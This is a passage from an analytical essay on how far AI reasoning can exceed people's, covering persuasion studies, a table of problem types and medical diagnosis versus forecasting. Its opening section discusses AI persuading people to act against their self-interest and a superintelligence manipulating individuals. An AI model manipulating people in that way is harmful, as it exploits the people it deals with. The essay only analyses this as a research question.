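The second prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their self-interest. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

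This is strong evidence that expert human persuaders are not near a general limit. It doesn't quite test the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly. A donor who hears a good case for malaria nets and gives £10 has less money but may have done what she wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test, in which participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity.

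A direct test would require researchers to persuade people to do something that harms them and that they would reject on reflection, such as handing their savings to a fraudster. Researchers can't ethically do that with real losses, and results from smaller stakes might not carry over to serious harm.

AI Impacts suggests that chaos in the brain might limit manipulation. If chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, even a superintelligence could not foresee how a particular person would respond to everything it said, which would make precise, long-term control of that person harder. But a fundraiser could triple the number of donors with an argument that persuades 30 people in 100 instead of 10, without predicting how each person will respond.

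### Where medicine fits

The following table arranges these problems roughly by how much of the necessary information the reasoner has at the start.

| Problem | What the reasoner lacks | How AI compares with people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | Nothing | Far ahead |
| Proving a theorem | Nothing | Has solved famous problems that people had not |
| Physics calculation | Usually nothing | 49 of 50 correct, but no people took the test |
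| Checking two drugs against a reference list | Nothing, if the list is right | Little room to improve on a simple program |
| Diagnosis from a patient's record | Sometimes the decisive test | Ahead of generalists, with few tests against specialists |
| Predicting an unrecorded drug interaction | Often a laboratory measurement or patients who took both drugs | Well above chance, but far from reliable |
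| Forecasting a distant political event | Much of what will decide it | Behind the best people in mid-2026 |

Diagnosis spans much of this range. Some cases are like the Jacobian conjecture, where the right answer is hard to think of but easy to confirm. For example, a vitamin C test could confirm the scurvy patient's diagnosis as soon as someone suggested it. A reasoner who considers more possibilities should do much better on such cases. Other cases are more like the physics problem with the curve, because two diseases fit everything in the record and no amount of thought will show which one the patient has.

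Similarly, some drug interactions can be predicted with only a short calculation from existing laboratory measurements, while others depend on something nobody has studied.

Measurements can help much more in medical diagnosis than in long-range weather forecasting. More accurate measurements of the atmosphere extend useful forecasts by only a few days, but a single blood test or scan can settle a diagnosis.

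### Buying evidence and running out of computing power

This division of problems may be too neat, because the evidence available depends partly on money and time. A hospital can order a scan, and a weather service can launch more satellites. The same patient's diagnosis may be evidence-limited at a village clinic and nearly self-contained at a hospital with a genetics laboratory. A reasoner who knows which measurement to order can turn the first kind of problem into the second.

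Having all the information doesn't guarantee an answer either. The opening position in chess contains everything needed to determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, and computers have worked out perfect play only for those with very few pieces left. Even the best chess program may therefore be far from perfect, and we can't measure how far without knowing the correct result for most positions. Similarly, the Riemann hypothesis needed no further information after it was stated in 1859, but for most of the time between then and 2026 that didn't help anyone find out whether it was true.

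Even a carefully written problem can omit something. After testing the agents, Chandra and colleagues found that two of their 50 problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer. A patient's record leaves out far more, and the doctor may not know what is missing.

The division is most useful for deciding what to do next. A doctor who suspects that a tired patient has an underactive thyroid could spend another hour thinking about the symptoms, but a blood test would be quicker and more reliable. A mathematician has no such test for a theorem and has to keep thinking. Someone forecasting next year's election can commission a poll but can't find out how later events will affect the vote.
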